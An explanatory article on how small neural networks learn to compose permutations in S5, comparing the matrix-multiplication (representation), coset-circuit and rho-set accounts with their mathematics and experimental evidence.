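# How neural networks learn to multiply in finite groups, and whether they all learn the same algorithm

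## The task, the mathematics it needs, and where the question came from

Group composition is a small mathematical task that researchers use to study how neural networks compute. A finite group is, roughly, a finite set of operations in which doing any two in succession has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form such a group. A network receives two operations, a and b, and has to predict their product ab, the operation that has the same effect as b followed by a. Small networks can learn to do this almost without error, even on pairs that weren't in their training data, but the training doesn't specify a method. To find out which method a network has learned, researchers work backwards from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This kind of reverse engineering is called mechanistic interpretability.

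Two teams studied the same kind of network and disagreed about how it multiplies. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network turns group elements into matrices and multiplies them. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and concluded that the neurons test whether the product lies in particular blocks of the group.

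### The network

The main test case is S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues used, each input is a one-hot vector: 120 numbers, all zero except for a 1 in the slot for that element. Two tables of learned numbers, the left and right embeddings, turn a and b into 256 numbers each. The tables are separate because the order of the inputs matters in S5. The resulting 512 numbers feed a hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of them and applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the neurons' outputs into 120 scores, or logits, one for each possible answer c, and the network's answer is the c with the highest logit.

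Nothing non-linear happens between the embeddings and the hidden layer, so those two steps collapse into one. Neuron i then amounts to three lookup tables: a number lᵢ(a) for every left input, a number rᵢ(b) for every right input and a number uᵢ(c) for every output. The whole network is

$$\text{logit}(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{128} u_i(c)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(l_i(a) + r_i(b)\big).$$

The network combines its two inputs only inside the ReLU, so any account of it has to explain how adding two looked-up numbers and clipping the sum at zero can compose permutations.

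Researchers like the task because they know the right answer for every input and can run the network on all of them, since S5 has only 120 × 120 = 14,400 input pairs. Replacing S5 with another group gives a new task of the same form, so they can check whether an explanation carries over. Mathematicians have also catalogued the structure of these groups in detail, which gives researchers a list of structures the network might use before they examine its weights.

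### Groups, subgroups and cosets

Every group has an identity element e, which changes nothing, and every element a has an inverse a⁻¹, which undoes it. The order of composition can matter. For example, if five objects are in the order ABCDE, swapping the first two places and then the second and third gives BCADE, but making the same swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one. In S5, the 24 permutations that leave the object in place 5 where it is form a subgroup, H₅, because composing two of them also leaves that object in place. A subgroup divides the whole group into equal-sized, non-overlapping blocks called cosets. H₅ divides S5 in two ways, into five left cosets or five right cosets, each with 24 permutations. The left coset gH₅ contains every product gh with h in H₅. Since h acts first and leaves the fifth object in place, g alone determines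 where it goes, so all the permutations in a left coset send the fifth object to the same place. The right coset H₅g contains every product hg. In these products g acts first and h leaves whatever is then in place 5 where it is, so all the permutations in a right coset bring the same object to place 5.

Each of the other places has a similar subgroup, H₁ to H₄. These subgroups are conjugate to H₅, meaning that each has the form gH₅g⁻¹ for some g and is the same subgroup with the places relabelled. Conjugate subgroups share cosets. For example, the permutations that carry the fifth object to place 1 form both a left coset of H₅ and a right coset of H₁. The coset account of these networks relies heavily on this overlap.

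One subgroup of S5 behaves more simply. Any permutation is a sequence of swaps, and the sequences that give the same permutation either all have an even number of swaps or all have an odd number. The 60 even permutations form the alternating group A5. Its left and right cosets coincide (mathematicians call such a subgroup normal), and its two cosets are the even and the odd permutations. Whether ab is even depends only on whether a and b are, just as with sums of even and odd integers. With H₅, knowing where a and b each send the fifth object is not generally enough to know where ab sends it. If a sends the fifth object to place 2 and b sends it to place 3, then ab sends it wherever a sends the object in place 3, which we don't know.

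### Representations and characters

A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each group element so that the product of two elements' matrices is the matrix of their product: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). This meaning is unrelated to the one in machine learning, where a representation is whatever a network encodes internally.

The rotations of a regular pentagon give an easy example. They form the cyclic group C5, whose elements are turns by 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps of 72 degrees. Each turn by an angle θ has a 2 × 2 matrix:

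$$\rho(\theta) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying two of these matrices adds their angles. No line in the plane stays in place under all the rotations, so the matrices cannot split into smaller blocks. Such a representation is called an irreducible representation, or irrep. Every representation of a finite group breaks down into irreps, and each finite group has finitely many of them.

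For S5 the obvious matrices are 5 × 5 and shuffle the entries of a list of five numbers. They do split. A list of five equal numbers looks the same after any shuffle, which gives a one-dimensional piece in which nothing moves. What remains is the four-dimensional standard irrep. S5 has seven irreps in all:

| Irrep of S5 | Dimension | Different matrix for every permutation? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial (every element becomes 1) | 1 | No |
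| Sign (even becomes 1, odd becomes −1) | 1 | No |
| Standard | 4 | Yes |
| Sign-standard (standard times sign) | 4 | Yes |
| Two further irreps | 5 each | Yes |
| One further irrep | 6 | Yes |

The squares of the dimensions add up to 120, the size of the group, which confirms that no irrep is missing. An irrep is faithful if it assigns a different matrix to each element. The sign irrep is not faithful and can only narrow the answer down to 60 permutations.

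The character of a representation, χ(g), is the trace of the matrix ρ(g), the sum of the entries on its diagonal. For the 5 × 5 shuffling matrices, the trace counts the objects that the permutation leaves in place. The standard irrep's character is that count minus one, which gives 4 for the identity, 2 for a single swap, and −1 for a permutation that cycles all five objects. A character never exceeds the dimension of its representation, which is 4 for the standard irrep, and it equals the dimension only when ρ(g) is the identity matrix. Characters can therefore be used to recognise a right answer, because if c = ab, then abc⁻¹ is the identity and χ(abc⁻¹) is as large as it can be. The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed computes its logits this way.

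Cosets and representations are related. Each entry of a 5 × 5 permutation matrix is 1 exactly when the permutation moves a particular object to a particular place, and the permutations that do this form a coset. Someone who finds evidence of one structure in a network should therefore expect evidence of the other.

### Modular addition, the simplest case

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. For example, 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5. Addition modulo 5 is also composition in C5, since turning a pentagon by three steps and then by four has the same result as turning it by two.

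The algorithm for this case came before the general one. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, that had learned to add modulo 113. They found that it adds numbers by adding angles. For some frequency ω, a multiple of 2π/113, the embedding turns a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and does the same for b. The middle of the network then combines them by the school identities:

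$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$
$$\sin(\omega(a+b)) = \sin(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) + \cos(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

The output weights hold cos(ωc) and sin(ωc) for every candidate c, and one more identity produces the score:

$$\cos(\omega(a+b-c)) = \cos(\omega(a+b))\cos(\omega c) + \sin(\omega(a+b))\sin(\omega c)$$

This last step is easy for a network because cos(ωc) and sin(ωc) are fixed numbers, so the step is only a weighted sum. The hard part is the middle step, where the network has to multiply two quantities that both depend on the input.

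Modulo 5 one can check the result by hand. For 3 + 4, the scores at steps of 72 and 144 degrees are:

| Candidate c | ω = 72° | ω = 144° | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Either frequency alone is enough to identify 2 as the answer. Using both widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones, because the two waves peak together at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. Extra frequencies matter much more with 113 numbers, because under a single frequency the best wrong answer scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. The transformer used five of the 56 available frequencies.

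The evidence for this reading is strong. A sum of five cosine waves accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with that sum, the test loss, a measure of error, fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. They also used ablation, which means removing part of a network to see how its performance changes. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five key frequencies, but slightly better than before when they removed all the others.

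Each frequency corresponds to a two-dimensional irreducible representation of the cyclic group. The sines and cosines are the entries of its matrices, and the score cos(ω(a+b−c)) is half its character at a+b−c. Chughtai and colleagues based their general algorithm on this correspondence.

### Grokking

These networks can fit their training data long before they generalise, which researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon answered all of those correctly while failing on the rest, as if it had memorised a table. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, and their tasks included S5.

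The network changes more gradually inside than the jump in its accuracy suggests. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did with only its key frequencies, and how well it did on the training data without them. Both measures shifted well before the jump. The network first memorises the training data, then gradually builds a circuit that generalises, and finally loses the memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps in this last phase, when memorisation stops interfering. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, drives the process because the general solution fits the training data with smaller weights.

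Chughtai and colleagues saw the same sequence in S5, over more passes. They trained on 40% of the pairs for 250,000 passes. In their main network, memorisation took about 2,000 passes, the general circuit formed over roughly the next 85,000, and the clean-up lasted until about pass 120,000. Both teams studying S5 worked on networks that had completed all these stages, so they disagree about how networks multiply once they have learned to do it correctly.

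### Where the question came from

In December 2022 Neel Nanda, who had led the modular addition work, published a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, with a chapter on algorithmic tasks. Nanda argued for studying these tasks because the models are tiny, the correct solution is available for comparison, and beginners can learn interpretability on them. Researchers can also use them to test methods for checking explanations, and to study a puzzling phenomenon such as grokking in a simple setting before looking for it in larger models. But Nanda was less excited about this category than about some others, and warned that it is hard to build a toy model that captures something real about a large one. Nanda called modular addition weird and guessed that none of its Fourier mathematics (the sines and cosines) would carry over to other problems, though the general approach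 might.

Group composition is not on the list. The nearest items in the algorithmic chapter are modular addition in a network with one hidden layer (3.3), modular subtraction (3.4), permuting lists (3.6) and automata (3.12), and item 3.17 leaves the choice of problem to the reader. Item 3.19 is about whether a result holds across random seeds, the arbitrary starting points of training, but it concerns a toy language task. Group composition is also missing from the algorithmic part of Jay Bailey's index to the list, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, and from all nine categories in the version on the site Coda, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The closest items in the Coda version are finding a task on which networks can learn several different sets of features (4.20) and explaining why a network learns the frequencies it does (5.5). The chapter on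 training dynamics includes the broader question of how far similar training leads to similar models.

Chughtai and colleagues say their project began differently, with a conversation at a party with Joe Benton and Sam Marks, who saw the connection between representation theory and S5. Marks contributed the core idea of the algorithm, and Nanda worked out the complete version. If their account is right, Nanda's guess about the Fourier machinery was wrong, at least for groups.

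Chughtai and colleagues' larger aim was to test the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes, and a circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them. Earlier support came mostly from image models, where Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in the early layers of many different networks. Universality matters because analyzing even one small network is slow, and researchers justify the work mainly by expecting the lessons to transfer to the large models people use. If universality fails, Chughtai and colleagues argued, the field should focus on interpreting those large models directly and on building tools to automate the work.

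Modular addition alone is a poor test of the hypothesis. Because 113 is prime, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other. The task therefore favours no frequency, and which ones a network learns may as well be random. The irreps of S5 differ in size and in how many group elements they can distinguish, so if networks consistently favour some irreps over others, experiments on S5 could show it.

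## Two accounts of the algorithm: multiplying matrices or testing cosets

Comparing the irreps that different networks learn makes sense only if the networks use irreps, and the two teams disagree about whether they do. Either multiplying matrices or testing cosets would solve the task, and each team supported its account with measurements and experiments on trained networks.

### Group composition via representations

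Chughtai and colleagues named their algorithm group composition via representations, or GCR. For an irrep ρ it has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Score every candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the character χ(abc⁻¹).

A network can easily look up the matrices, because its embeddings are already tables. Scoring is easy for the same reason as in modular addition. The unembedding can store the fixed matrices ρ(c⁻¹), so the trace is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(ab). The ReLUs have to do the remaining step, which is multiplying ρ(a) by ρ(b).

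Characters are largest at the identity, so the score peaks at c = ab. Multiplying any element g of a finite group by itself enough times gives the identity, so some power of ρ(g) is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of ρ(g), the factors by which it scales certain directions, are therefore complex numbers of size 1. The trace of the d × d matrix ρ(g) is the sum of its d eigenvalues, so it can reach d only if they all equal 1, which makes ρ(g) the identity matrix. If ρ is faithful, this happens only when c = ab.

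One faithful irrep is therefore enough to solve the task, but a network can also add up the scores from several, which can widen the lead of the right answer just as extra frequencies do in modular addition. Here are the scores for S5 from the standard and sign irreps, sorted by how c differs from the right answer:

| abc⁻¹ | Number of candidates c | Standard | Sign | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (c is right) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
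| One swap | 10 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Cycle of three objects | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two separate swaps | 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cycle of four | 30 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Cycle of five | 24 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cycle of three and a swap | 20 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With the standard irrep alone, the right answer scores 2 higher than the closest wrong answers, which are one swap away from it. Adding the sign irrep lowers the scores of all those wrong answers, so the margin grows to 3.

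When GCR uses the rotation matrices of a cyclic group, it becomes the sine and cosine algorithm for modular addition. The hidden layer of the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied shows this multiplication. For one frequency, the output weights used a combination of neurons whose main terms were 44.6 cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − 43.6 sin(ωa)sin(ωb). The two coefficients are nearly equal, so these terms add up to roughly 44 cos(ω(a+b)).

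*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, notes that the GCR algorithm provably gives correct answers, while the evidence that trained networks implement it is empirical.

### Evidence from the main S5 network

If a network uses GCR, its logits should be sums of characters, which researchers can check without looking inside the network. Chughtai and colleagues compared the logits of their main S5 network with the characters of every irrep. The correlation was 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for sign and zero for the others. Since the characters of different irreps are uncorrelated, the squared correlations can be added to show that the two irreps together account for 84.8% of the variance of the logits. Replacing the logits with this two-irrep approximation cut the test loss by 70%, so the rest of the variance wasn't improving the network's predictions.

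The characters of the learned irreps explained less of the variance in three other S5 networks than in the main one, at only 39%, 59% and 60%. Chughtai and colleagues attribute this to the ReLUs, which can only approximate the multiplication and produce by-products that affect the logits. In all three networks, the loss fell when they kept only the part of the hidden layer's output that corresponds to ρ(ab), which supports their explanation.

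The lookup tables also fit the account. The architecture doesn't restrict the numbers in them, but in the main network nearly all of the tables are weighted sums of the same 17 lists: the 16 entries of the standard irrep's 4 × 4 matrices, and the sign. The standard irrep accounts for 93.0% of the variance of the input tables on both sides, and the sign irrep for another 6.95%. In the output tables uᵢ, the two irreps account for all but 5.96% of the variance.

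The neurons divide by irrep. Of the 128, 119 are used for the standard irrep, 7 are used for sign, and 2 never fire. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give some theoretical support for this pattern in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, which analyses a similar network that squares its inputs instead of applying the ReLU. They proved that, from almost any random starting point, training drives each neuron towards a single irrep (or an irrep and its complex conjugate). Their proof assumes an idealised form of training on every input pair, so it doesn't directly cover the S5 networks, which were trained on 40% of the pairs.

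GCR depends most on the hidden layer containing ρ(ab). The layer does contain it, but ρ(ab) makes up only 11.3% of the variance of the standard neurons' outputs. ρ(a) makes up 39.6%, ρ(b) makes up 37.1%, and about 12% fits none of the three. Chughtai and colleagues used ablations to test which parts matter. Removing everything except ρ(ab) left the loss unchanged. Removing the standard irrep's ρ(ab) raised it from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 that a network would get by giving all 120 answers equal probability. Removing the sign irrep's ρ(ab) raised it to just 0.0009, which makes sense because the sign irrep only helps to widen the correct answer's lead.

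Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices themselves. After a change of basis, the hidden layer gave the standard matrices ρ(ab) with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸, while the same procedure failed for irreps that the network hadn't learned. In that basis, the output weights had the pattern of the trace formula. When they replaced the neurons' outputs with the exact matrix entries, the loss fell by 70%, to 7.00 × 10⁻⁷. These results are good evidence that the hidden layer contains ρ(ab) and that the network depends on it, but weaker evidence that the neurons compute it by multiplying matrices.

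### How ReLUs could multiply matrices

Chughtai and colleagues spelled out the multiplication only for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers. Let s(a) be 1 if a is even and −1 if it is odd. One kind of sign neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(s(a)+s(b)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + s(a) + s(b) + s(a)s(b)\big).$$

Apart from the constant, this is an equal mixture of s(a), s(b) and their product, which is why each accounts for 33.3% of the variance of the sign neurons. Four neurons are enough to isolate the product:

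$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s(a)+s(b)) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s(a)-s(b)) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s(a)-s(b)) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-s(a)+s(b)) = 2\,s(a)s(b)$$

The output weights supply the minus signs. The main network spreads this calculation over seven neurons, but the number was often exactly four.

Chughtai and colleagues only sketched how a network might multiply larger matrices. A similar formula with four ReLUs multiplies any two numbers chosen from −1, 0 and 1, but it needs a constant added inside each neuron, and the main network has no such constants. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices entry by entry would also take 64 products and, at four ReLUs each, 256 neurons, twice as many as the hidden layer has. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to use a method that needs fewer products, such as Strassen's algorithm, but they didn't identify one in the weights.

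The problem is much easier if neurons square their inputs, because xy = ¼((x+y)² − (x−y)²) for any two numbers. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) used identities like this to construct a network with one hidden layer that performs GCR exactly. For two inputs, their general construction takes 12d³ neurons for an irrep of dimension d, or 768 for the standard irrep of S5. It doesn't explain how 119 ReLU neurons would perform GCR.

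### Coset circuits

In Stander and colleagues' account, the ReLUs compute something simpler. A neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, and the two numbers cancel when the product ab lies in a particular coset.

The simplest example is a neuron that tests whether the product is even. Its left value is 1 for an even permutation and −1 for an odd one, and its right value is the reverse. If a and b are both even or both odd, the product is even and the values cancel. If a is even and b is odd, the values add up to 2 and the neuron fires. If a is odd and b is even, they add up to −2, which the ReLU turns into zero. So the neuron fires only if the product is odd, but the product is also odd in one of the three cases where it doesn't fire. A second neuron with all the values reversed fires in that case. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least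 two sign neurons, and the two accounts agree about these neurons.

The test is simple because the even permutations form a normal subgroup. H₅ is not normal, so knowing where a and b each send object 5 isn't enough to determine where ab sends it, but a neuron can use a different fact about each permutation. Suppose the neuron tests whether ab carries object 5 to place 1. The right permutation b acts first and carries object 5 to some place j. The left permutation a then carries whatever is in some place k to place 1. The product ab therefore carries object 5 to place 1 exactly when j = k.

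In the example that Stander and colleagues give, the neuron's left value is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 as k goes from 1 to 5. Its right value is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 as j goes from 1 to 5. The sums are:

| | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 | j = 4 | j = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **k = 1** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| **k = 2** | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **k = 3** | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **k = 4** | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
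| **k = 5** | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The values cancel in exactly 5 of the 25 combinations, the ones where the product carries object 5 to place 1. In the language of cosets, the left permutations that share a value of k form a right coset of H₁, and the right permutations that share a value of j form a left coset of H₅. The neuron tests for the coset that the two subgroups share. (Stander and colleagues write this coset as σ(1) = 5, because their notation records which object ends up in each place.)

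The ReLU then discards part of this information. It turns the ten negative sums into zeros, so the neuron outputs zero in 15 combinations, and the product is in the coset in only five of them. If the neuron fires, object 5 has gone somewhere other than place 1, but if it outputs zero, object 5 could be in place 1 or elsewhere. Again a partner with reversed values solves the problem, since it fires in the ten combinations where the first neuron's sum is negative. Together the two neurons give 2|j − k|, which is zero only when the product is in the coset.

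S5 has 25 tests of this kind, one for each pairing of an object with a place. Every permutation passes exactly five of them, and those five specify where each object goes. The output weights can lower the score of c whenever a neuron rules out a coset that contains c. The right answer then loses no points, and every other candidate puts at least two objects in the wrong place and loses points for each. With two neurons per test, this takes 50 of the 128 available neurons.

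Stander and colleagues inspected the output weights and reported that the networks do almost exactly this. The output weights of neurons that test for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was close to zero for neurons whose subgroups were conjugate but not identical. The networks also used other subgroups, often with only one or two neurons each, but every network had at least a few neurons based on the subgroups H₁ to H₅ or their equivalents in S6, the group of all 720 permutations of six objects.

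### Evidence for coset circuits

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. They found the pattern by plotting the values that neurons receive before the ReLU. One neuron's left values were almost constant on each coset of a subgroup with 20 elements, called F₂₀. To look for the same thing elsewhere, they defined a measure of coset concentration. For a subgroup H and a lookup table f, it is

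$$C_H(f) = \frac{\sum_{gH} \mathrm{Var}\big[f|_{gH}\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[f]},$$

the variance of f within each coset, added up over the cosets and divided by the variance of f over the whole group. If f has a single value on each coset, the measure is zero. If f has nothing to do with H, it is roughly the number of cosets, which is 5 for H₅. A score below 1 for H₅ therefore means that the average variance within a coset is less than a fifth of the total.

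S5 has 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455, few enough to try all of them on every neuron. Over 99.2% of the neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup, and most of those scored below 10⁻⁶. The structure appears during training. The F₂₀ neuron's score was 2.96 after 100,000 passes through the training data and less than 10⁻⁵ after 130,000. In a typical S5 network, the median score dropped abruptly from about 1 to almost 0 as the loss on unseen pairs became small.

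To find out whether the networks rely on these neurons, Stander and colleagues removed the ones with the worst scores. Removing every neuron that scored 1 or more did not change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and the other two fell to 99% and 98%. This is a mild test, because it removes only about one neuron per network. With a stricter cut-off of 10⁻⁵, the median network lost 24 of its 128 neurons, and at least three-quarters of the networks still had perfect accuracy. At 10⁻⁷, the median network lost 42 neurons and many networks failed, but the median accuracy was still 100%.

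They also altered the S5 networks in ways for which the coset account makes definite predictions:

| Change to the trained network | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of the left values | 0% | 22.39 |
| Reverse the sign of the right values | 0% | 22.36 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
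| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Add noise with mean 0 | 97.8% | 0.0017 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 |

Swapping the left and right embeddings reduces the network's accuracy to chance. The account predicts this because the left table holds information about k and the right table holds information about j, so neither can replace the other.

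Reversing one sign does more damage than that. In the example neuron, the values would then cancel when j + k = 6 instead of when j = k, and both conditions hold only when j = k = 3. In the other four combinations that should pass, the neuron or its partner now fires and marks down the right answer, which explains why the accuracy falls below chance. Reversing both signs leaves every cancellation where it was and swaps the two partners' roles.

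The most striking result came from replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which cut the networks' loss by a factor of about five million even though they had never run with it during training. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and the x part is only a number for a added to a number for b, with no information about how the two combine. Under the coset account, a neuron that outputs |x| can fully test membership without a partner.

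The noise experiments show that zero matters as a threshold. Stander and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the values entering the ReLU. The noise did more harm when it raised the values by 1 on average than when it lowered them by 1. A neuron whose values cancel should output zero. Lowering its input doesn't change that output, but raising the input makes the output positive.

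## What separates the accounts, and whether they can be joined

Stander and colleagues argued that coset circuits explain most of the evidence for GCR, but that GCR does not explain some of their own evidence. They looked for matrix multiplication in the hidden layer and found it only for the sign irrep. They also found no matrices of the other irreps in the embeddings. The lookup tables do concentrate on particular irreps, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported, but Stander and colleagues attributed this to the tables being constant on cosets.

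Logits can also correlate with characters without any matrix multiplication. Suppose a network scores each candidate c by counting the objects that c and ab send to the same place. This count is the number of left cosets of H₁ to H₅ that c and ab share. Each such object corresponds to a place that abc⁻¹ fixes, so the count equals χ(abc⁻¹) + 1, where χ is the standard character. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version for subgroups whose cosets involve only one irrep besides the trivial one.

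They added that the two accounts cannot be equivalent, because subgroups and irreps don't match one to one. S5 has far more subgroups than irreps, and the cosets of most subgroups involve several irreps. For example, neurons based on the ten symmetries of a pentagon used one of the two five-dimensional irreps in some networks and the other in the rest, yet behaved the same way. Under GCR, these would be two different circuits. But Stander and colleagues could not explain why each neuron ends up using only one irrep when its cosets allow several.

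Their last objection was that GCR doesn't predict the improvement from replacing the ReLU with the absolute value. This objection is weaker than it looks. Chughtai and colleagues wrote out only one multiplication in full, the four-ReLU formula for the sign irrep. That formula still works with the absolute value, which just doubles its output. For larger irreps they never specified how the ReLUs multiply, so GCR makes no clear prediction.

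### Vectors that an irrep only permutes

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, trained the same kind of network and concluded that both teams had described single neurons correctly but missed how the neurons combine. Their explanation uses what they call a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep ρ permute, so multiplying any vector in the set by any ρ(g) gives a vector in the set.

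The standard irrep of S5 has a ρ-set of five vectors. They come from the five lists that have a 1 in one place and 0 in the others, which the 5 × 5 permutation matrices shuffle. Subtracting 1/5 from every entry removes the component that no permutation changes. The list (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) becomes v₁ = (4/5, −1/5, −1/5, −1/5, −1/5), and the other four become v₂ to v₅. These five vectors are evenly spaced on a sphere in the four-dimensional space of the standard irrep. If g moves the object in place j to place k, then ρ(g) turns vⱼ into vₖ. The ρ-sets of smaller irreps are easier to picture. Wu and colleagues found the corners of a tetrahedron in the weights of networks trained on S4, the permutations of four objects, and the corners of an icosahedron in networks trained on A5.

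Wu and colleagues use a and b for vectors, so from here on the two inputs are x and y and the candidate answer is z. Each neuron in a circuit has its own pair of vectors, b and b′, from a ρ-set B. All the neurons in the circuit share one further vector, a. Apart from scaling, the neuron's three lookup tables are

$$l(x) = b^\top\rho(x)a, \qquad r(y) = -a^\top\rho(y)b', \qquad u(z) = -b^\top\rho(z)b'.$$

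If b = v₁, b′ = v₅, and a has dot products 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 with v₁ to v₅, then the left value depends only on which place's object x moves to place 1, and the right value depends only on where y moves object 5. Both match the values of Stander and colleagues' example neuron exactly. The output weight is −4/5 if z is in the coset that moves object 5 to place 1, and 1/5 otherwise, so the neuron lowers the scores of the candidates in that coset whenever it fires.

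The new finding is that the circuit has a neuron for every pair (b, b′), which makes 25 for the standard irrep. (Often several neurons share a pair, but they are scaled so that every pair has the same total weight.) The circuit's score for z is

$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,b'\in B} b^\top\rho(z)b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(b^\top\rho(x)a - a^\top\rho(y)b'\big).$$

Because ρ(x) and ρ(y) only permute B, one can relabel the vectors in the sum. Let p = ρ(x⁻¹)b and q = ρ(y)b′. As b and b′ run through all the pairs, so do p and q. The matrices are orthogonal, meaning that transposing one gives its inverse, so bᵀρ(x)a becomes pᵀa and bᵀρ(z)b′ becomes pᵀρ(x⁻¹)ρ(z)ρ(y⁻¹)q. The score is now

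$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{p,q\in B} p^\top\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,q\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a^\top(p-q)\big).$$

The inputs appear only in x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance. Because of it, the circuit treats all 14,400 input pairs alike, and the correct answer leads by the same margin on each.

For the standard irrep, it is easy to see why the right answer wins. Write g for x⁻¹zy⁻¹ and aⱼ for the dot product of a and vⱼ. Two different vectors in the ρ-set have a dot product of −1/5, and each has a dot product of 4/5 with itself, so the sum reduces to

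$$f = \text{constant} - \sum_{j=1}^{5}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a_{g(j)} - a_j\big).$$

If g is the identity, nothing is subtracted. If the five values of a differ, any other permutation carries at least one object to a place with a larger value, so every wrong answer loses points. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, a candidate one swap away from the right answer loses between 2 and 8 points. Under GCR, all ten of these candidates would lose the same amount, because a character has the same value for every swap. In this example the standard character accounts for only about 53% of the variance of the scores. Chughtai and colleagues found similarly low figures in some networks and attributed them to by-products of the ReLUs, but a circuit of this kind would produce such figures even when working perfectly.

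The formula also explains the absolute-value result. ReLU(t) is half of t plus half of |t|, and the vectors in the ρ-set add up to zero, so the t terms cancel in the sum. The circuit therefore doesn't need a reversed partner for each neuron. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value doubles every score, which squares the odds in favour of the right answer and makes an already tiny loss far smaller.

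The circuit still does something close to matrix multiplication. Weighted sums of its neurons give the matrix ρ(x)Zρ(y), where Z is a fixed matrix that depends on a and B. In GCR, Z would be a multiple of the identity. Wu and colleagues note that the identity would separate the right answer from the wrong ones, but don't show that a ρ-set circuit can produce it. So their account doesn't fully explain how Chughtai and colleagues could recover ρ(ab) itself so precisely from one network.

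### One irrep and constant on cosets

Wu and colleagues call a lookup table a projected ρ-set if it has the form f(g) = aᵀρ(g)b, where b belongs to a ρ-set and some non-identity element fixes b. Any such table has the properties that both earlier teams observed. The formula expands to a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g), so the table lies in one irrep. The elements that fix b form a subgroup H, which is H₅ when b = v₅. For any h in H, ρ(gh)b = ρ(g)ρ(h)b = ρ(g)b, so the table is constant on each coset gH.

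The argument also runs the other way. Suppose a table lies in one irrep, so that f(g) = tr(Aρ(g)) for some matrix A, and is constant on the cosets gH. Averaging it over each coset changes nothing, but it replaces ρ(g) with ρ(g)P, where P is the average of the matrices of H. P projects onto the vectors that H leaves fixed. If these all lie along one line, in the direction of a unit vector b, then P = bbᵀ and

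$$f(g) = \mathrm{tr}\big(A\rho(g)bb^\top\big) = (b^\top A)\,\rho(g)\,b,$$

which is a projected ρ-set.

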